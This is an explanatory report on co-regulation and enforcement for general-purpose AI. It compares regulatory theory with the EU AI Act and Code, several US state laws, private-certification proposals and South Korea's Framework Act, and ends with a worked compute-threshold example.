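# Co-regulation and enforcement for general-purpose AI: how regulators and companies share the work

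## What co-regulation is and why it is applied to general-purpose AI

Under co-regulation, the law sets a duty and the penalties for breaking it, while the companies under that duty help write or apply the detailed rules. Governments have long used versions of it in coal mining and food processing. The European Union now applies it to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can do many kinds of work, and other businesses build them into their own products.

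The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on the companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies. The Act states most of the duties in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice and to the companies' own procedures. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, sees this as part of a wider turn in technology law towards binding obligations whose technical content comes largely from industry and expert bodies.

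### One duty written three ways

Before a new model goes on sale, someone should find out how much it would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

Under self-regulation, the developer announces that it will test for this, but it has no legal duty to do so. It picks the tests, decides what counts as a worrying result, and may drop the testing next year if a rival is about to launch first.

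At the opposite end, the state writes the procedure itself. A regulation specifies the hacking tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the model gets, and the score above which the company may not release the model. The company follows the procedure, and an inspector checks that it did.

Under co-regulation, the statute requires the developer to assess and reduce the risk that its model will give attackers serious help, and sets a penalty for failing to do so. The developer, perhaps with other companies and the regulator, works out which tasks to test the model on and what score should trigger extra safeguards. The regulator can reject a weak method, demand the results, and punish a developer that ignores the method it agreed to.

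Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, notes that in practice the label "self-regulation" covers schemes ranging from private arrangements without any legal rules to systems in which the state enforces rules that it has let others write. Since a scheme's name reveals little about how it works, it is more useful to ask who writes the detailed rules and who can punish a company for ignoring them.

### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

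Much of the theory behind the middle option comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book meant to move past the dispute between deregulators and supporters of strong state control. Under one of its proposals, enforced self-regulation, each company writes rules for its own circumstances. A public agency approves the rules, or sends them back if they fall short of minimum standards set by the legislature. Unions and consumer groups may comment. The company also sets up its own inspection unit, and government inspectors spend most of their effort checking that this unit is independent and tough. If management overrules the unit, the unit's head must tell the agency or face prosecution. A company that breaks its own approved rules commits an offence, as it would if a parliament had written them.

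Ayres and Braithwaite use "coregulation" only for an industry association policing its members under government oversight. Carey uses it more broadly, for any arrangement in which public and private bodies openly share the drafting and enforcement of rules. The broader sense suits AI better because the EU scheme contains both rules that the industry shares and rules that a single company writes for itself.

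They claim several advantages, of which speed probably matters most here. When a new hazard appears, a uniform regulation has to wait until the agency has dealt with objections from every kind of firm. Under enforced self-regulation, the agency tells all firms to write stricter rules at once, and the willing ones start following theirs while the agency argues with the rest. They also claim that insiders make better inspectors. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, the parent company normally sent three inspectors twice a year for over a week each time, while the health department sent one person for one day a year.

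None of this works if a company can ignore the agency without consequence, so they propose an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The steps differ between industries, but they must be gradual, because a regulator whose only sanction is closing the business will rarely dare to use it, and companies know this. Gradual escalation also removes the reward for stalling. Without the threat of something worse, a company that can bargain over compliance has good reason to hold out, even when complying would be cheap.

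A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. Self-regulation forms its base, and enforced self-regulation comes next. The top two levels are both detailed state rules, first with penalties that the regulator may impose and then with penalties that it must impose. Companies that want to stay near the base have a reason to make the lighter arrangement work.

The central prediction is that the harsher the final sanction, the less often anyone will need it. The book's evidence for this is suggestive at most. A study of ninety-six Australian agencies found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, but the data admittedly could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite's later web page *Responsive Regulation* treats flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid, which readers have often taken to be the whole theory.

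Seen this way, the EU's timetable is a little odd. From August 2025 to August 2026, companies had duties but the AI Office could not fine them for breaches, so it had only the base of the pyramid to work with. Companies knew that fines were coming, which must have given them some reason to comply.

### Regulating the way a company plans

Enforced self-regulation describes a relationship between one company and one agency, but it does not settle when a government should prefer that relationship to an ordinary rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) addresses this question by looking at where in a company's work the law intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes the equipment or method. A performance-based rule sets the result, such as a limit on a pollutant, and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires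 the company to study its own risks, decide how to control them and, in some versions, carry out its plan. Under one such rule, American meat processors must identify where contamination could enter, choose the points where they can stop it, set their own limit for each point and keep records.

Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when two conditions both hold. The first is that government cannot measure the harm, or a good proxy for it, at reasonable cost. The second is that the companies differ so much, or their technology changes so fast, that no single prescribed method would suit them all. If the harm is easy to measure, a performance rule is usually cheaper. Government can prescribe a method when the companies are alike and their technology is stable.

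Advanced AI seems to meet both conditions. Nobody can measure the break-ins that a model has made easier the way an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, and some of the disasters that worry legislators have never happened. A testing method that suits one model may also be useless for its successor.

The same article contains a small formal model of what the law has to compel. Let *C* be the cost of planning. Let *E(M)* be the net gain the company expects, before planning, from carrying out a plan, and let *M* be the actual gain or loss it discovers once the plan exists. This gives four cases.

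| Before planning | After planning | What the law must compel |
|---|---|---|
| *E(M)* − *C* is positive | *M* is positive | Nothing: the company plans and acts unprompted |
| *E(M)* − *C* is negative | *M* is positive | Planning only: the company then finds that acting pays |
| *E(M)* − *C* is positive | *M* is negative | Carrying out the plan: the company studies the problem willingly and then balks at the bill |
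| *E(M)* − *C* is negative | *M* is negative | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also see a problem with the third. If a company knows that it will have to carry out whatever its plan recommends, *E(M)* falls, and the company has a reason to plan less or to hide what it found. A duty to act therefore needs to be paired with a duty to plan openly. The problem looks serious for AI, because a law that required safeguards only against known dangers would reward developers for not looking for them. A developer that searched hard and found a dangerous ability would have to pay for safeguards, while a developer that ran a weak test would not.

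Scholars often discuss this as meta-regulation, which *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) defines as a deliberate effort to get private firms to create their own internal regulations. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* (Coglianese and Nash) describes the government as directing companies to govern themselves while keeping the power to judge whether they do so adequately. *It runs in the family* (Gilad) puts enforced self-regulation, management-based regulation and meta-regulation into a single family, so there is little point in treating them as rival doctrines.

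Scholars dispute whether this family of approaches deserves its reputation. Simon's *Meta-Regulation in Practice*, which draws on seventeen years of study of the Australian energy industry, argues that the theory relies on questionable assumptions about how moral and rational the participants are. Coglianese answers that the regulators Simon studied were passive and weak, so the book documents abdication and doesn't count against meta-regulation. This is fair as a point of definition, but a theory becomes hard to test if its defenders exclude every failure. Abdication and meta-regulation also look much the same from the outside, because in both the company writes the rules and the regulator mostly reads them.

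### Why a general-purpose model is a different kind of product

Most of the AI Act follows the pattern of product safety law and sorts AI systems by use. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in a machine, for example, or if it is used in a sensitive field that the Act lists. Carey recounts how ChatGPT upset this scheme because it had no particular use to sort by. It appeared in late 2022, well over a year after the Commission's proposal, and legislators responded by adding a separate category.

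Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that builds a system on someone else's model is a downstream provider.

The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act ties this risk to the most capable models, whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that depend on the model.

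The maker of a single-use product such as a lift controller knows what the product is for, so it can list most of the ways the product might fail. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot make such a list, because one model may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions for customers the provider never meets. The danger therefore depends on what the model can do, whatever anyone intended. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them. If the model gives bad advice or can be fooled by a simple trick, every product built on it may inherit the fault, and a downstream provider may be unable to fix it.

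The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means a failure that cascades through connected institutions. Carey points out that the risks of general-purpose models arise largely outside the model, when it interacts with society, and that harms to democracy or equality are far harder to quantify than a failing bank. On this reading, the Act uses the term in place of knowledge about the risks. The Act also abandons the graded approach it takes elsewhere, since a model either carries systemic risk or does not. The criticism seems right that the term is vague, but when outcomes are vague, Coglianese and Lazer would expect a duty to plan to work better than a fixed limit.

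### The knowledge gap cuts both ways

Supporters of co-regulation for these models argue first that the provider has much of the knowledge needed to regulate them, because it trained the model, holds the records of how it behaved and employs many of the people who know how to test it. They also argue that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulation written in 1992 would tend to freeze controls at the state of the art of 1992, and few industries change their methods as quickly as AI. Co-regulation is also more practical here because only a few companies, most of them very large, build the most advanced models, so a regulator can read what each of them submits. Approving each company's rules separately would swamp an agency that had thousands of small firms to supervise, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that direct government inspection may be more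 efficient in such industries.

The objection also starts from the company knowing more than its regulator, which lets it write weak rules and then judge its own compliance. In the hacking example, the developer could choose outdated tasks, allow the model too few attempts and set the alarm threshold just above the score it expects, and every document it filed would still be accurate. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated this objection and admitted that there was "no satisfactory answer" to it, except that businesses also find ways around rules that governments write. Carey, who still regards regulation as essential, goes further and argues that the Act lets providers help decide what the risk is, and so appears to address the risk while leaving its existence and scope open.

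How much weight this objection should get depends on the alternative. A regulator that cannot tell a good hacking test from a bad one is not equipped to write the test itself, though it might learn to judge tests before it learns to write them.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal, written before any of the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. It distinguishes principles, such as a requirement that advanced systems be safe and secure, from rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities by a named protocol. Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they leave companies less certain and are more expensive to enforce. The paper proposes starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties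 watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Over time the regime would probably move towards rules, at different speeds for different duties.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this approach and accept that anyone who rejects them may prefer more rules from the start. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are young, and that companies' incentives differ from the public interest, all of which is hard to dispute. They also assume that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for firms of this size. Their assumptions about the regulator are more doubtful. They assume that it has limited expertise and access to information, but that it can judge a company's practices better than it could prescribe them. Both may be true, but then close oversight has to begin before the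 regulator is fully able to provide it, and the whole sequence depends on how fast the regulator can hire and learn. Some duties need not wait for the regulator to build this capacity. For example, a law could require every provider of an advanced model to run some test of the model's hacking ability long before anyone could justify a single score at which the provider must withhold it.

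## Choosing how to divide the work between regulator and company

A legislature that wants every developer to test its models for hacking ability must also decide who works out the details of the test. Lawmakers have made very different choices since 2024, some of them only weeks ago. It helps to ask who writes the detailed rules and who can punish a company, but also who checks the company's work and what happens to a company that doesn't take part.

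In the European Union, a central regulator enforces a statute that is accompanied by a voluntary code. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks. Illinois also requires an outside auditor. Some scholars propose that government-licensed private bodies supervise developers, and California has enacted a much reduced version of that idea. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on companies' promises, while South Korea has a ministry oversee developers.

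| Arrangement | Whom it covers, and from when | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Who can punish | A company that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of general-purpose models, since August 2025; heavier duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ training operations | Independent experts with industry input, then each provider in its own framework | AI Office and external evaluators | Commission, since August 2026: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Owes the same duties and must show compliance another way |
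| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue; since 1 January 2026 | Each developer | The developer, with the public reading its reports | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation | No opt-out |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California; from 1 January 2027 | Each developer | The developer, with filings to a state office | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million | No opt-out |
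| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California; registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Each developer | An independent auditor, every year | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million | No opt-out; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | Companies that the government designates | Licensed private regulators, within public targets | The private regulator, with government checking it | Private regulator and government | Breaks the law |
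| Ball's certification (proposal) | Developers that opt in | Competing private bodies | The certifying body, under public oversight | The body can withdraw the certificate | Stays open to lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors; criteria by 2028, register by 2029 | The state for auditors' qualifications; auditors propose their own methods | Whichever auditor a developer chooses to hire | The state can remove an auditor | Nothing |
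| White House accord | Six companies, since 29 September 2026 | Each company | The company and its outside auditor | Nobody | Nothing |
| South Korea, Framework Act | Systems of at least 10²⁶ operations, since 22 January 2026 | Science ministry | Science ministry | Science ministry: up to 30 million won | No opt-out |

### A statute, a code and one central regulator

The EU's detailed rules are mainly in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code). A provider may sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the process for a signatory with a systemic-risk model. The company writes a safety framework with defined levels of risk and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It then assesses the model and reports the results. If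 it finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

This arrangement is useful because someone outside the company can object to the content of its rules. If a provider tests its model on outdated hacking tasks, the AI Office can argue that the method doesn't meet the Act's requirements, even if the provider followed its own framework exactly. The Code is also easier to revise than the Act. A company gains little by refusing to sign the Code, because its duties come from the Act.

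The drawback is heavy dependence on one office, which needs both expertise and political support. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that EU enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile and that the Act's implementation has repeatedly slipped. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, consider his criticism but find that the published record can't yet settle it. Their survey covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer at home. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are binding law. Governments outside the EU have borrowed much of its vocabulary but few of its binding requirements, and none places a binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model, which the survey counts separately from a duty to assess risk.

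It is also unclear how much the EU's approach affects models sold elsewhere. One view in the literature that Schwab and colleagues review is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the fuller paperwork only for Europe. The opposing view is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market costs too much. Both can be right about different duties, since filing a report in Brussels doesn't affect a user in Texas but training a model to refuse certain requests probably does.

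### Publishing a framework and being held to it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose whether third-party evaluators took part. Risks count as catastrophic if they could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security.

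This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency in California approves a safety framework. The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it protects the model from theft, but the developer writes the actual rules. The Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework but has no comparable power over a company whose framework requires too little.

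That gap affects what a careful lawyer will let a company publish. The Attorney General can check a promise to make five hundred attempts at every hacking task much more easily than a promise of "appropriate testing", so the lawyer will tend to prefer the vaguer wording. Publication partly counters this, because researchers and customers can compare frameworks and notice when one is vague. A company that weakens its framework must also publish the new version with a justification. It is hard to know in advance whether the potential embarrassment is enough to offset the legal advice.

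One advantage of the law is that California could start without first building an expert regulator. A prosecutor with modest technical help can compare what a company promised with what it did. This is very attractive to a state worried about how quickly it could hire specialists, and it may explain why other states copied the design.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the text close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services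 will receive companies' filings. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with fifteen days in California.

### Adding a compulsory auditor

If nobody outside a company checks its framework, the Attorney General has to wait for a whistleblower or a disaster to reveal a problem. Illinois tries to close this gap with an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as modelled substantially on California's and New York's. The audit is the main addition, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats it as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance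 to independent verification.

From 1 January 2027, the law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The statement identifies the developer, its main owners and its contacts. The developer also pays a share of the agency's costs. From 1 January 2028, it must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.

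Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

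Such an auditor could find a skipped test that no outsider would otherwise hear about. It is less likely to fix a weak framework, because its job is to audit compliance with the law, and the law's most important requirement is that the company follow a framework it wrote itself. The auditor may recommend better compliance procedures, but it has no power to declare that the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is wrong. Illinois has therefore strengthened the checking but, like California, still lets companies write their own frameworks.

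California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made audits compulsory earlier, from January 2026. According to the text from the California Legislature, the Attorney General could have demanded the auditor's unredacted report. Illinois gives its Attorney General access to the report with the redactions the law permits, including those for trade secrets and cybersecurity. Companies have real secrets to protect, but it is odd to withhold them from the only official who can bring a case, especially since Illinois law already exempts the unredacted report from freedom-of-information requests.

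The sanctions are also small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. A company that ignores the registration rule, which resembles a licence requirement, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, about $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. The Act contains no power to suspend a model, so Illinois has the lower and middle levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid but not the top. The fine alone gives a company only a weak reason to comply, though it might still do so to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits.

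Lawyers disagree about what the growing number of state laws means for companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all of them. The second view seems more accurate for frameworks and transparency reports. DLA Piper (2026) finds the laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audit, so a single framework could probably serve all three states. Incident reporting is more complicated, because the same accident may have different reporting deadlines in different states.

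### Letting private bodies do the supervising

An auditor under the Illinois law applies rules that someone else wrote. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a much larger role for private organisations. Government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show they know how to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator of its choice. These regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete by finding cheaper or better methods. Government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

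Private regulators are appealing because government no longer has to invent a good hacking test itself. Several of them try different tests, and a method that catches more problems at lower cost should win customers. They can also pay enough to keep specialists from leaving for industry, which a public agency often can't.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) keeps the competing private bodies but makes certification voluntary. A government-authorised body would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when a customer misuses its model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital couldn't recover damages from the developer simply because the model had helped.

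Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach to governance is best, so several should compete. He also thinks the private bodies could act as go-betweens for developers, who could gain from sharing what they learn about safety but risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly with rivals.

Few developers will opt in to the scheme if courts rarely hold them responsible for customers' misuse. If courts often do, the protection is valuable to developers, but the public gives up a serious sanction in exchange for a certificate. That exchange is good only if the certificate prevents more harm than the threat of litigation would have, which is an empirical question. Ball's design at least lets a company that dislikes the terms stay under ordinary law.

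Under both designs, private bodies might compete on leniency. The company chooses and pays its supervisor, so a body that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid for ratings of their own securities and could shop for a better one. Developers that want a credible seal of approval might still choose strict supervisors, but those with something to hide would prefer lenient ones.

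Most of the proposed safeguards put the private bodies under public supervision. In Hadfield and Clark's design, a private regulator that fails to deliver the required outcomes can lose its licence. Ball proposes that government review the private bodies periodically and revoke the authorisation of any that ignores a client's breaches. Banning fees that depend on the result also helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please a client in order to be hired again the next year.

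These safeguards work best when government can tell whether a supervisor is doing a bad job. For food poisoning or factory accidents, it could compare the records of different supervisors' clients. The worst harms from advanced AI are too rare for this, so the clients of a lenient supervisor and a strict one might have identical records for years. The difficulty of measuring harm therefore makes regulatory markets hard to police, though it counts in favour of management-based regulation. Government would have to judge the quality of the supervisors' tests directly, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let it do without. Re-testing a few certified models without warning might be enough, and would need fewer staff than supervising every developer.

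California's SB 813 was initially close to Ball's idea. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) summarises an early version that could have shielded developers of certified models in civil cases. A later version, which the California State Assembly analysed, included a state commission on AI standards and a category of "advanced safety standard". Newsom signed a much more limited law on 9 September 2026, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes neither the commission nor the protection for developers.

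By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and write procedures for suspending an organisation, taking account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and failure to follow proper standards. These measures are sensible answers to the leniency problem, but the law does not require developers to hire one of the organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

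Dropping the shield removes developers' main reason to seek certification and much of their reason to shop for an easy certifier. A developer may still want an audit to show a jury that it took care, or because a customer or insurer asks for one. The bill is more accurately described as a way to identify qualified assessors in case a later law makes developers use them, though *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment.

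A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version requires the same agency to set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if another relationship would impair their independence. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

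The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that a 2025 version of the bill would cost the agency an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. According to the California State Assembly, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that audits are expensive and that the auditing industry is still developing. That is a fair reason to delay a compulsory audit, though the industry may develop slowly if few companies have to buy audits. Illinois's audit requirement will create some customers a year before California's register has to open. The Illinois law calls for auditors with "demonstrated competence" but doesn't require them to appear on any register.

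### A voluntary accord and a ministry's orders

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. He signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

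An accord can commit the largest companies on a single day, without waiting for Congress, and it lets them try out practices that legislators may later make compulsory. Its promise of outside auditors resembles the Illinois rule. But nobody can fine a company for dropping its auditor, and the accord doesn't bind companies that never signed. A signatory that misled customers about its audits might face a case under ordinary consumer-protection law, though that law would not stop a company from openly abandoning the accord when a rival pulled ahead.

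South Korea takes the more traditional approach, in which the state imposes duties directly on companies. Its Framework Act on AI (also called the AI Basic Act) took effect on 22 January 2026. An operator whose system took at least 10²⁶ operations to train must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister publishes the detailed method for meeting these duties. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach.

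Because the Korean ministry writes the instructions itself, a company has less room to set itself an undemanding standard, and every company works from the same instructions. But the ministry has to know what good risk assessment looks like and revise its instructions as models change. The penalties are also small. The fine for ignoring a corrective order is up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A state that writes the rules itself may therefore put less pressure on a company than one that lets the company write them. Legislators can decide who writes the rules separately from how heavy the penalties are.

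### What a federal law would change

The American state laws could all be temporary. When Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, he said, according to the Daily Herald, that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and in September 2026 the text of SB 813 still treated SB 53 as existing law.

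Congress has more power because a federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of a broader draft they had released earlier. The definition of a frontier AI framework in U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) matches the Illinois definition word for word, so the states have at least given Congress wording to work from.

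Illinois has prepared for a possible federal law by letting its agency designate one as equivalent, so that a developer that follows the federal law counts as complying with the state one. To qualify, the federal law must require comparable incident reporting and independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A federal law with transparency duties but no audits wouldn't qualify, although Congress could still override the Illinois Act outright. Congress may therefore end up choosing between California's design and Illinois's.

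### One model in Brussels, Sacramento and Springfield

Suppose Larkmoor, a fictional developer in San Francisco with $2 billion in annual revenue, finishes a model in spring 2028. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company sells the model in Europe and throughout the United States, and the laws are the same as in October 2026.

Larkmoor has signed the Code, so the AI Office already holds its full safety framework. Before releasing the model in Europe, the company tests it for hacking ability, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning. In California, it has published its framework and publishes a transparency report with the model. No official approves either document. In Illinois, it has kept a disclosure statement on file since January 2027 and published a framework in January 2028. It now has to hire an auditor for the year, who may not finish until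 after the model is on sale. Larkmoor could also look for a verification organisation under SB 813, if California has designated any by then, but it is not required to.

Now suppose Larkmoor promises in its framework to make five hundred attempts at each hacking task, but a team under deadline breaks that promise and runs fifty. California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million, but would first have to find out, perhaps from an employee. In Illinois, the auditor should discover the shortcut and describe it in its report, and Larkmoor must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The Illinois Attorney General could also seek up to $1 million (0.05 percent of Larkmoor's revenue). In Europe, the AI Office could demand the test records, and the maximum fine would be $60 million (3 percent of worldwide turnover).

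The outcome would be different if the framework had promised only fifty attempts and experts agreed that this was far too few. Larkmoor would have kept its promise, so California's Attorney General could not sue it for breaking one, and the Illinois auditor could report that the company followed its framework. The AI Office could still object, because the Act requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, regardless of what the framework promises.

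## Deciding which models and companies are covered

The AI Office can object to Larkmoor's fifty attempts only if the AI Act covers Larkmoor's model. That depends on whether the model is general-purpose, whether it carries systemic risk, who its provider is and whether it has reached the EU market. The Act deals with these questions in fairly abstract terms, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add numbers and examples. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

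### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act's definition contains little that a developer can measure, so the European Commission looks first at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large amount of data.

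The figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech is above it but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one job. A model below the figure is still general-purpose if it can competently do many jobs.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform downstream providers about them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A free and open-source licence removes the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires separate permission above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify.

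### Counting to 10²⁵

The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced, and so carries systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* has the same figure. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act.

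Suppose Larkmoor plans a second, smaller model with 300 billion active parameters and trains it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The European Commission gives an approximation for large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The guidelines give the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Some models use only part of themselves at a time, so for those it makes sense to count the active parameters. Larkmoor's sum is:

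6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵

The model is well above the threshold. Larkmoor could check the result by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At the speed and utilisation the guidelines assume for Nvidia's H100, ten thousand chips would take about nine weeks to train the model. The guidelines accept an estimate accurate to within 30 percent.

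Larkmoor must make this estimate before the main training run begins. It must then notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting, because later training adds to the total.

### Contesting the presumption, and designation

Larkmoor may argue in its notification that this model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. Larkmoor bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast test scores. Larkmoor can't rely on good safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still carries the risk, and the safeguards are part of the provider's duty to reduce it. The heavier duties still apply while Larkmoor contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs Larkmoor, which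 must notify again if the facts change substantially.

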